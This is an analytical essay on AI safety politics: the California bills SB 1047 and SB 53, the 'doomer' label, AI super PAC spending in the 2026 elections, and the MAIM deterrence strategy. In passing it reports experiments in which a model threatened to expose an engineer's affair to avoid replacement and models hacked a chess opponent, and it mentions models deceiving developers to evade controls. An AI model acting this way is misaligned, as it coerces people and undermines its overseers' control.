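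Parts of the message resemble a mild version of the distraction charge. Newsom contrasted SB 1047 with the more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days, and he listed deepfakes, privacy and workforce disruption among the current concerns. Those bills differed from SB 1047 in their demands as well as their wording, so their success does not show that Newsom would have signed SB 1047 if its supporters had focused on concrete harms such as deepfakes.

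Newsom's veto message doesn't mention China, prison or open models, the investors' main themes, though it begins by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Brice (2024), in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*, later wrote of a16z's "winning crusade" against the bill. The lobbying may well have been decisive, but the evidence for that is the veto itself, since Newsom gave other reasons for it.

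### What changed in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a working group to prepare a report on regulating the most advanced models. Pelosi had earlier cited criticism of SB 1047 by Fei-Fei Li, one of the group's three leaders. The group published its report in June 2025, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 to put some of its recommendations into law. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as the stricter bill, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* calls SB 53 its "weaker sequel".

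| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with annual revenue over $500 million |
| Harm to prevent or report on | "Critical harm": mass casualties or $500 million of damage | "Catastrophic risk": over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
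| Core duty | Take reasonable care to prevent the harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
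| Drafting | Bill sponsored by advocacy groups | Bill based on the governor's expert report |
| Anthropic | Benefits outweigh costs | Formal support |
| Outright opponents on record | 19 (June 2024) | 5 (September 2025) |

SB 53 still has legal force. A large company that publishes a framework and then ignores it can face a penalty, and employees who assess catastrophic risks are protected if they report a danger. But each company writes its own framework, and the law sets no minimum safety standard for it. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation, and SB 53 allows at most $1 million. However, SB 1047's penalty would have applied only after harm or an imminent threat, while SB 53's also covers a missing document or a late report.

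Wiener had started the summer with a stronger bill. The version that the committee examined in July, in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), gained a requirement for outside audits from 2030, but this was gone by September. The committee's later analysis, *SB 53* (11 September 2025), lists other concessions to opponents. Legislators had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

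### Whether softer words or lighter duties made the difference

SB 53 describes the danger in stronger terms than SB 1047 did in most respects, which suggests that softer language was not what won Newsom over. It refers to "catastrophic risk" where the earlier bill referred to "critical harm". It also explicitly lists a model "evading the control" of its developer or user as a danger, which SB 1047 had covered only indirectly. Companies must report cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls, if this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. Newsom signed the bill even though critics of SB 1047 had called these fears hypothetical.

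The language around the bill did become calmer. The title now referred to transparency, and the committee described a "very light-touch approach". In September 2025 the committee still cited the extinction statement, but in a single sentence after several pages on other risks. The committee had relied on open letters in 2024, but it could now describe experiments. In one, a model that learned it would be replaced threatened to reveal an engineer's affair. In another, models losing at chess tried to hack their opponent. Wiener's own statements changed less because they had contained little alarm in 2024, when he praised AI's benefits for medicine and the climate and called for "responsible, appropriate guardrails".

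SB 53 also had different backers. The Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor, and the other two sponsors stayed. Supporters now included Common Sense Media, several parents' organisations and the California Federation of Labor Unions. A governor might find that coalition easier to join than one made up mostly of AI safety groups and small technology firms. But the Future of Life Institute, the Existential Risk Observatory and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative also registered their support. If any association with people who warn of extinction were enough to sink a bill, their support should have hurt SB 53.

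SB 53's lighter duties were closer to what the companies already did. Anthropic wrote that the bill would formalise practices it and many other leading developers already followed, and contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. A company loses little by supporting a law it already obeys, and it gains some protection from competitors who might cut safety work to save money.

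The remaining critics were also arguing about costs. The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and a third association jointly asked for smaller fines, more protection for trade secrets and 60 days to correct violations. In 2024 the Chamber had worried about SB 1047's effect on startups, but in 2025 the three associations complained that SB 53 exempted small developers. They used the language of catastrophe themselves, warning of the "very real risks" from those developers' models. The governor's working group had said much the same, so the argument was not simply an excuse. Still, it shows that opponents can find new grounds for objecting when a bill changes, as the stakes explanation predicts.

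Opposition became smaller and more polite, but the concessions won over fewer trade groups than the table might suggest. The three associations wanted amendments in July and still wanted them in September, although by then they acknowledged real improvements. The committee noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, because the latest amendments had appeared only the week before. The counts of outright opponents, which fell from 19 to 5, also come from different stages of the two bills, and 4 more organisations opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it.

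Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 do little to explain why he signed SB 53. He had objected that SB 1047 singled out the largest models, but SB 53 does too, and its revenue threshold narrows the group further. He had also objected that SB 1047 didn't distinguish high-risk uses from ordinary ones, and SB 53 doesn't either. He had asked for adaptable rules, but SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the computing threshold from 2027, while SB 53 only lets a department recommend changes to the legislature. SB 53 clearly met only his request that the rules be based on expert evidence, and that evidence came from a group he had appointed.

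That leaves two good explanations for the signature. The law cost companies much less, and it followed the recommendations of a report that the governor had commissioned, which made it awkward to reject. Comparing the two bills can't show which mattered more, because both changed at once. In the year between the two decisions, the Senate had also rejected the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, and Congress had still passed no general AI law. Newsom mentioned the lack of a federal framework when he signed, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, although he had made the same point in his veto.

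I would put most weight on the lighter duties, with the working group a close second and the calmer presentation some way behind.

The calmer presentation may have helped slightly, since it let Newsom describe the bill as balanced. But if a strict bill had used the same calm language, the Chamber of Commerce could still have made its arguments about liability, and the investors would still have had their reason to campaign against it.

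New York's RAISE Act comes closer to that test. The version the legislature passed in 2025 defined its risks much as SB 53 did but allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. If the size of the penalty matters more than the description of the danger, the industry should have fought the RAISE Act harder than SB 53. An industry-funded campaign did later target Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's author.

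## The "doomer" label in national politics and the 2026 elections

The campaign against Bores was part of a national effort by AI executives and investors to elect a Congress that would regulate AI lightly. People on their side often call those who want stricter rules "doomers". The 2026 elections are a poor test of how much damage the word does, even though both sides spent tens of millions of dollars on them. By then, opponents of stricter rules were using the word for people who had never predicted extinction, and the campaigns hardly used it in their messages to voters.

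### From peak oil to AI

The word "doomer" is older than the argument about AI. By 2008, people on internet forums about peak oil, the point at which world oil production starts to fall, were using it for anyone who expected the decline to make society collapse. Some used it about themselves. In 2018, users of the website 4chan drew the doomer as a man in his twenties who had stopped trying. The word reached a wider public a year later, through arguments over a New Yorker essay in which the novelist Jonathan Franzen doubted that anyone could still avert a climate catastrophe.

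In most of these uses, a doomer is someone who has more or less given up. The label fits AI safety advocates poorly, because people who lobby for a law presumably think it could help. It fits Yudkowsky a little better, since he said he expected everyone to die, but even he was asking for a treaty.

People in the field used to speak of the "AI safety" or "AI alignment" community. Yudkowsky came to think that people working on more fashionable problems had taken over the term "AI safety", so he promoted "AI notkilleveryoneism" instead, but few others adopted it. In one online exchange, a critic of the field offered to stop saying "doomer" once its members chose another name, which the critic considered their job. Until then, the critic saw only an inaccurate term and a rude one to choose from, and preferred the rude one. Another participant thought the only way to establish a new name was for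 somebody to start using a catchy one and see whether it spread.

The critic has a point about the missing name, but "doomer" isn't accurate either. It covers both Yudkowsky and a researcher who puts the risk at 5% and wants companies to publish their safety tests. Accepting the name might make it less hurtful, as it perhaps did for the peak-oil forums, but it would also attribute to the researcher a forecast they don't believe.

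No published experiment or survey appears to have measured how the "doomer" label affects a speaker's credibility. Researchers could test this fairly easily by attributing the same warning to an "AI doomer", an "AI safety researcher" or a speaker with no label, and asking people how much they trust it. They should also vary what the speaker wants, because the label may do the most harm to people with modest demands. For now, the main evidence that the label damages credibility is that opponents keep using it, which shows only that they expect it to.

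### David Sacks and the wider use of the word

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until early 2026. On a podcast in May 2025, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he called losing control of superintelligence and widespread job loss "legitimate things to worry about", but his first complaint was that people were hyping both far beyond the evidence. His main example was Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had warned of heavy losses of office jobs and of AI helping people to make biological weapons. Sacks suspected there was an agenda behind these warnings.

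In August 2025 he wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", as Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*. He argued that the leading models performed about equally well, with none racing ahead, and that they still needed people to instruct them and check their work. In the same post he dismissed "apocalyptic predictions of job loss" as overhyped. He was now counting forecasts about employment, as well as fears of a machine takeover, among the things doomers had got wrong.

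Two months later Sacks accused Anthropic, which had just backed SB 53, of using "fear-mongering" to pursue regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the company they are supposed to restrain. The accusation is hard to reconcile with SB 53, which leaves startups almost untouched.

The phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" followed in November, in a post by Sacks that blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a $1 billion campaign (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). Sacks relied on the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with extinction from AI and traces much of their money to a few donors, above all Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Some of these groups want a moratorium and others want strict regulation. But the label now also covered people who had proposed no law, since her map includes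 university laboratories and blogs, and the foundation had paid for safety research at OpenAI and Anthropic.

A handful of donors fund much of the field, as Weiss-Blatt says, and the public is entitled to know it. But her $1 billion is the total those donors gave to study or reduce the risk, far more than anyone spent on publicity. Sacks argued that the money changed public opinion, citing a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many other ways for that gap to show the effect of donations. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not what the billionaires talk about. If the donors were trying to make the public fear extinction, they got little for their money, since Trippenbach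 and colleagues found that this theme moved people less than any other they tested.

By January 2026 "doomer" had taken on an even broader meaning. When Sacks warned that pessimism could lose America the AI race, Fortune (2026) explained the "doomer mindset" as the view that unconstrained AI will eventually be a net negative for humanity. That definition could cover anyone who thinks AI needs some rules to turn out well.

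Sacks had left the White House by April, but he kept making the argument. In August 2026 he attacked a proposal, which he attributed to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, for a body that would test AI models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences and are known for their queues, and predicted that the delays would let China take the lead. This objection is more serious than the one about SB 53, because compulsory testing could well slow releases, and large companies could withstand the delay more easily than small ones.

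Sacks's choice of targets counts against the message explanation. He treated warnings about jobs, which use concrete-harm framing, and warnings about biological weapons, which use security framing, much as he treated talk of a takeover, so an advocate who switched from extinction to unemployment would still have been a target. His targets mostly shared support for regulation, which fits the stakes explanation better. The extinction warnings still did some of the damage by giving him the word "doomer", which would otherwise have been an odd label for the people behind a testing agency.

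In remarks that circulated in December 2026, Sacks voiced a similar fear, saying his biggest worry was a company training a superintelligence to see itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions. He called it "a recipe for Frankenstein". He was again criticizing Anthropic, but a researcher who said the same about every leading laboratory would probably count as a doomer.

### Republicans on both sides

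Trump sided with the industry and pushed to stop states from regulating AI. Two polls cited by Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, suggest that by late 2025 his voters had not followed him, which would have made AI safety a partisan issue. The Pew Research Center found that nearly identical shares of Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Gallup found that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep safety rules even if AI then developed more slowly. Neither result concerns extinction or a pause, so voters may have been more divided about those.

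Some prominent conservatives openly opposed the White House. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, told the New York Times that Sacks was a quintessential example of ethical conflicts, as quoted in emptywheel's *David Sacks and the Entire American Tech Stack Win!* (2025). Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, blamed Sacks for making the president's AI policy unpopular. In Weigel (2025), *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Toscano urged Trump to listen to religious Americans, workers and child safety campaigners.

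Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck later endorsed a declaration on AI policy alongside Bernie Sanders and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the declaration's priorities included "Keeping Humans In Charge" and making AI companies accountable, and that labour unions and a conservative think tank also signed. These supporters back much of what the safety field wants but don't necessarily expect AI to kill everyone, so "doomer" describes the coalition poorly.

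Elected Republicans were also split. Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah introduced a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear risks. Many Democrats, meanwhile, accepted help from the industry. By June 2026, the three candidates who had gained most from the largest industry super PAC were all Democrats, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry’s*.

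Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that policymakers now either embrace AI safety or, like the Trump administration, push back against it. She blamed this polarisation on the large sums of money going to both camps, not on anything the advocates had said about extinction.

### Leading the Future, Public First and the Bores primary

Most of that money went through two networks of super PACs. Leading the Future began in August 2025 with funding from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. It wants one light set of federal rules to replace state laws. Its founders copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections, supporting the industry's allies in both parties and opposing its critics. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI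 fight* reported that Leading the Future and Fairshake share a spokesman, Josh Vlasto.

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First to support candidates who want stricter AI rules. Amodei gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions more to a related nonprofit, on condition that the money not go to elections. Critics who say that safety rules serve Anthropic could therefore point to a real financial connection, though Anthropic would also have had to obey those rules.

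Leading the Future chose Bores as its first target in November 2025, when he was far behind the leaders in a crowded Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Vlasto and his colleague Zac Moffatt accused him of "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would handcuff the country's ability to lead on AI. Bores had proposed the RAISE Act, a bill setting safety rules for large developers. He told Weigel that his opponents sounded terrified of him, and the attention seems to have helped his campaign at first.

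In June 2026 Bores lost to Micah Lasher. NDTV Profit reported that Leading the Future had spent $8 million against him and Public First had spent $15 million for him. Sledge, using federal records, put the two networks' combined spending at $21.3 million, slightly less than the sum of those rounded figures. Either way, Bores's supporters spent nearly twice as much as his opponents.

Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Voters in the district therefore weren't choosing between a supporter and an opponent of regulation, and the result doesn't necessarily mean they rejected AI safety. Bores had also started well behind, so he might have lost even without the attack.

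The attack was meant to warn other politicians, but Leading the Future lost some support over it. OpenAI employees objected so strongly after the primary that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. In October the investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. Bores thought the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue.

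### What the advertisements said

The super PACs called the AI safety community "doomers", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. But a typical advertisement of theirs promoted Chris Gober, a Republican candidate in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior", and its closest reference to AI was a line about investing in technology to "defeat China". Texas Public Radio's *AI-aligned super PACs are pouring millions into Texas congressional races* (2026) reported that American Mission, the Republican arm of Leading the Future, spent about $372,000 on showing the advertisement.

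Public First's committees were just as discreet. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reported that an ad for Maloy, whom Public First supported, quoted Trump's praise of her. Another AI-funded ad praised a Democrat from Oregon for standing up to drug companies. The committees had names such as Jobs and Democracy PAC, which gave viewers little hint of who was paying.

At least one ad did discuss AI. Alliance for a Better Future bought it in Kansas to help the Republican senator Roger Marshall. The ad promoted AI and warned that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would try to regulate it "for their benefit", according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). It presented AI regulation as a left-wing cause without mentioning doom. Marshall lost, but AI groups spent only $81,000 on him, so his defeat doesn't prove much.

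None of the ads quoted in these reports calls anyone a doomer. Other ads may have used the word, particularly in the campaign against Bores, but it wasn't a standard attack line.

The insult appeared online instead. *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, by Lorenz and Johnston, links Leading the Future's network to several fake accounts that mocked its opponents. One of them, "Doomers are dumb", appeared on X in July 2025, ten days after a nonprofit tied to the network filed its founding papers. In October, when the nonprofit began campaigning publicly, the account switched from generic jokes to AI. It started arguing with "Jonathan Doomer", supposedly a man who had quit his job to warn people about the technology. He first posted about AI on the same day. The timing is only circumstantial evidence, but if the same people ran both accounts, they invented both the doomer and his critic.

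The campaigners seem to have kept the word for politicians, journalists and people who already followed the argument. They probably had good reason to keep it off television, since many voters wouldn't know what a doomer was, and explaining it would remind them of dangers that most already took seriously. Because the label stayed off television, the election can't show how voters respond to it. At best it shows that experienced strategists with more than $50 million to spend didn't expect the label to win votes.

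### Forty-one of 48 and ten of 17

Published totals for AI money in the 2026 elections range from about $10 million to $250 million, mainly because they count different things.

| Total | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | Cryptocurrency and AI groups together | White |
| $79 million | AI super PACs, in 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
| Over $63 million | Public First, by its own count | NDTV Profit |
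| At least $54 million | Leading the Future | NDTV Profit |
| $50.7 million | Both networks, primaries only | Sledge |
| About $10 million | Leading the Future, general election only | Stan |

The two networks' own totals add up to $117 million, well above the $79 million counted seat by seat. Some of the difference went to races outside Congress, such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on Byron Donalds, the Republican who became governor-elect of Florida. Some may have paid for staff or for advertising that named no candidate. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future also sent more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware, which makes it harder to see what the money bought. A watchdog alleges that routing money this way broke disclosure rules.

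After the vote on 3 November 2026, both sides claimed success. NDTV Profit reported that 41 of the 48 candidates Leading the Future had backed (85%) were elected to Congress, with two more races still uncalled. Winning both would raise its success rate to 90%. Of the 17 candidates Public First had backed, 10 (59%) won.

Win rates are weak evidence of influence, because a group can raise its own by supporting candidates who are going to win anyway. Suppose that neither network changed any result, and that candidates win 97% of the time in safe seats and 40% of the time in contested ones. A group that backs 40 candidates in safe seats and 8 in contested seats should then expect 42 winners out of 48. A group that backs 5 in safe seats and 12 in contested seats should expect about 10 out of 17. These seat counts are invented, but the results match both networks' records.

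Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. White calls this a "back the winners" strategy and traces it to the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 one crypto group endorsed 39 candidates, 27 of whom already had at least a 90% chance of winning. A high success rate achieved this way is mostly advertising for the super PAC, though the money isn't necessarily wasted, since a new member of Congress may feel grateful for it.

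*Election results*, White's tracker of cryptocurrency and AI money, scored the super PACs' spending in the primaries for 88 seats. The groups got the result they wanted in 80 of those seats (91%), but only 72% of their money was spent on the winning side. They lost more often where they spent heavily, presumably because those races were more competitive.

In November the combined groups lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, and they had spent $74.7 million on those nine. That total is misleading about AI, because about $64 million of it was cryptocurrency money spent on one Senate race in Ohio.

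Leading the Future's clearest defeat was in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points. Two committees linked to the network spent $4.8 million (just over $4.1 million, according to NDTV Profit) on the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. Andrews had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline", so the AI insult in this race targeted the industry's candidate. But a national swing large enough to give Democrats control of Congress may explain the result better than the nickname does.

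The same swing makes Public First's record harder to interpret. Its winning candidates included Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote a major AI law in Colorado. Wiener was elected to Congress even though opponents had once linked his SB 1047 to "hypothetical existential risks". But he and Rutinel are both Democrats, and most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost. Party seems to have mattered far more than candidates' positions on AI.

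Candidates who received the industry's support did not always agree with it. Donalds endorsed state AI rules that Leading the Future's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and warned that AI "could also destroy our kids".

Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, also brought up extinction on election night. In his victory speech after a decisive win, he attacked technology executives for building bunkers while warning that their own AI "risks human extinction". He used the warning to accuse the companies of hypocrisy, and he evidently wasn't afraid of sounding like a doomer.

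Speeches like his may please safety advocates, but they could also turn AI regulation into a Democratic cause. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that an AI law needs 60 votes in the Senate, so advocates will need Republican votes. Several of the Republicans that Public First backed lost their elections.

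## Security framings and whether they avoid the backlash

American policymakers in both parties want to stop China from dominating AI. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) calls this a rare point of agreement and compares their view of the contest to the Cold War. Advocates who need votes from both parties therefore have a reason to present AI risk as a national security issue.

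Security framing usually changes who does the harm. In an extinction warning, an AI system might pursue its own aims and release a dangerous virus it has designed. In a security warning, a terrorist asks the system for help designing the virus, or a hostile state gets hold of the system first. The remedies tend to change too. Governments can test the system before release, guard it against theft, restrict chip exports and threaten rivals who misuse it. They already have agencies that do this kind of work for other weapons, and most of these measures let companies keep building AI.

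### A threat to sabotage superintelligence

The most developed example is *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025. Hendrycks had organised the one-sentence extinction statement two years earlier. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running Scale AI at the time, which supplies data to AI laboratories and works for the US military.

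Their argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built it first might become so powerful that even rivals with nuclear weapons could not resist. It might also lose control of the system, which would harm its rivals too. Either way, the rivals would have good reason to stop the project. Large AI projects are also fairly easy to damage, because they depend on huge data centers and a lot of electricity. If every state knows that its rivals would wreck a bid for dominance, none has much reason to attempt one. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear attacks in the Cold War.

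They describe a ladder of escalation, on which a state would move up if milder measures failed:

1. Spying on the rival's project.
2. Covert sabotage, for example by insiders or hackers who quietly spoil a training run.
3. Open cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or power supply.
4. Physical attacks on data centers.
5. "Broader hostilities", which could include threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

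The ladder therefore includes the attack for which critics denounced Yudkowsky, with something worse above it. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect that cyberattacks would usually make physical ones unnecessary. They want states to build data centers far from cities, and to make the ladder clear in advance so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a wider war. Yudkowsky had also wanted such warnings.

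The rest of the strategy, which is more conventional, calls for keeping chips and dangerous AI systems away from terrorists and for strengthening the United States in its competition with China. It rejects a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the capabilities that a moratorium would forbid and no state could be sure that the others were complying. The conclusion also rejects the "doomer" outlook.

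If MAIM worked, however, it would slow AI down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence a promising strategy despite its dangers. It points out that a state in a race wants to slow only its rival, whereas mutual deterrence slows both, though it argues that deterrence probably could not stop progress permanently. Even so, MAIM resembles a call to pause the most dangerous projects, but it relies on threats of sabotage instead of a treaty.

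### The same airstrikes, two years apart

| | TIME article, 2023 | *Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Written by | The co-founder of an AI safety nonprofit | The head of another one, a former head of Google and the head of an AI contractor |
| Written for | The general public | Officials and specialists in national security |
| Danger | Superhuman AI kills everyone | A rival dominates the world, terrorists gain new weapons, or people lose control of AI |
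| Main demand | An indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs | Deterrence, limits on the spread of dangerous AI, and competition with China |
| Who might strike a data center | States that have joined a moratorium | Any state that feels threatened by a rival's project |
| What would provoke a strike | A GPU cluster outside the agreement | A bid for dominance |
| How the text puts it | Governments should be willing to strike | Governments probably would strike |

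As the last row shows, Yudkowsky told governments what to do, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors mostly predict what governments would do anyway and explicitly deny that they advocate attacks. A critic who wants to accuse them of calling for violence therefore has no sentence as convenient to quote as Yudkowsky's.

But the paper also recommends maintaining the system of deterrence that it predicts. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of Hendrycks's organisation, promoted the paper with a statement that policymakers "must put this strategy into action", which treats the strategy as a recommendation rather than just a prediction. A threat of sabotage also deters only if the state making it is prepared to carry it out, so the two texts differ less than their wording suggests.

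Readers in Washington may not have needed the softer wording. In an online discussion of the paper, one participant from the policy world could not understand why people in AI safety regarded any mention of military force as a gaffe. In Washington, this person said, the gaffe would be to call something a major threat to national security and then rule out using the military against it. Another participant recalled hearing that Yudkowsky's mention of strikes was one of the worst things anyone had ever done for AI policy, on the evidence that opponents had mocked it on Twitter.

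A third participant thought Yudkowsky could predictably have done better by writing for national security readers, setting out an escalation ladder and explaining how states would reach an agreement and detect violations. The participant also considered him far too confident of doom, and different wording would not have answered that complaint.

### How specialists received the paper

The paper got a respectful hearing in places where Yudkowsky's article would have been an odd fit. Lawfare, an American outlet on law and national security, interviewed Hendrycks and introduced MAIM as a "provocative new concept". In the commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND, an institute that advises the US government on defence, assessed the paper's proposals and what they meant for the debate on AI policy.

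Some who respected the proposal still disagreed with it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls MAIM "profoundly destabilizing", because each side would be threatening to start a war when neither could define the point at which a rival's AI becomes dangerous enough to attack. Spies might not learn of it in time, and states would watch each other almost to the point of paranoia. If a state did reach superintelligence before anyone struck, it could then prevent the strike. The AI Frontiers article likewise argues that governments would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the three authors admit. Wildeford also doubts that the strategy would work, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

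A further objection concerns the size of the prize. *The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong* treats the choice between cooperating and racing as a game, and argues that the hope of almost unlimited power would tempt states into ever more reckless risks. Some simple algebra shows how this objection connects with the one about spying. Let *V* be what a state gains by reaching superintelligence first, *C* what it loses if a rival disables its project, and *d* the chance that the rival manages this in time. A state that cares only about its expected gain will race unless

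*d* > *V* / (*V* + *C*).

If winning is worth nine times the loss from being sabotaged (*C*), the rival's sabotage must succeed more than 90% of the time to deter the attempt. As the value of winning grows, the required success rate approaches 100%, and no intelligence agency is that reliable. In the Cold War, *C* was the destruction of one's country, but on the lower steps of the MAIM ladder it may be only a ruined training run. Moving up the ladder increases *C* but also raises the danger of war.

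A leader who thinks a superintelligence might escape control has much less to gain from building one. This lowers *V* in the formula, so a less reliable threat is enough to deter them. MAIM therefore works best if governments share the field's fear of losing control. That fear is also the part of the message that is easiest to leave out when AI is framed as a security issue.

*Against racing to AGI* argues that if laboratories learned to protect themselves against cyberattacks and other sabotage, the only threat left would be a missile strike, and the balance would become dangerously unstable.

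Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They argued that states will be inclined to sabotage their rivals with or without a doctrine, and that the right measures can make this inclination stabilising. This answers critics who treat MAIM as an invitation to attack. It is less convincing as a reply to those who doubt that states would know when to attack, because a state may have good reason to stop its rival and still misjudge the rival's progress.

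The paper fared better than the TIME article, at least among specialists. They questioned whether deterrence would work, whereas many of Yudkowsky's critics had questioned his sanity. But a handful of specialist responses can't show that nobody ridiculed the paper, and it differed from the article in more than wording. Fewer people read a strategy paper than an article in TIME, so the calmer response also fits the publicity explanation. A former head of Google co-wrote the paper, and he is hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. By 2025 the public had also had two years to get used to the subject. American companies would gain from parts of the paper's strategy, but they would have gained nothing from the worldwide shutdown Yudkowsky demanded.

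The comparison does rule out one simple view, that any mention of attacking data centers makes a speaker unacceptable in serious company.

### Vance in Paris

On 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the successor to a 2023 summit in Britain on AI safety. According to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. He also told governments to be suspicious when a large company asks for safety rules, because the rules might benefit the company more than the public.

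Vance took danger from abroad much more seriously. He said that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and he promised to block such efforts, "full stop". He also said he would protect American chips from theft and keep adversaries from acquiring AI that threatens "all of our people". He dismissed safety in the same speech, but the safety rules he disliked would fall on American companies, while these security measures would fall mainly on foreign governments.

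Listeners interpreted Vance's speech in ways that suited them. Brundage, in *Emergency blog post*, noted that Vance had also said safety can't be thrown aside entirely. *Take JD Vance's AI Speech Literally* welcomed the speech as a setback for a "Doomsayer" narrative that it accused leading AI companies of spreading. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, praised a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue. The Chamber stood to gain from lighter regulation, so its approval fits the stakes explanation.

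More than 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's declaration. The United States and Britain did not, according to PBS News' *Vance rails against excessive regulation at Paris AI summit*.

### Two institutes lose the word "safety"

Three days after Vance's speech, Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute was being renamed the AI Security Institute. The government gave reasons other than accommodating Washington, though the timing could suggest that motive.

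The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the risks the new name is meant to reflect, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, to work with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". But Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

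Kyle and Hogarth were largely right about extreme risks and less so about bias. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the new remit a significant departure from the broader aim the government had announced in November 2023. That aim had covered social harms such as bias and misinformation as well as the risk of people losing control of AI. Kyle kept the concern about losing control. In a written statement ten days after the renaming, which the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) page reproduces, he cited a report led by Yoshua Bengio and said that risks might come "from the models themselves". The change was therefore a bigger setback for critics who had called extinction warnings a distraction than for the people who gave those warnings.

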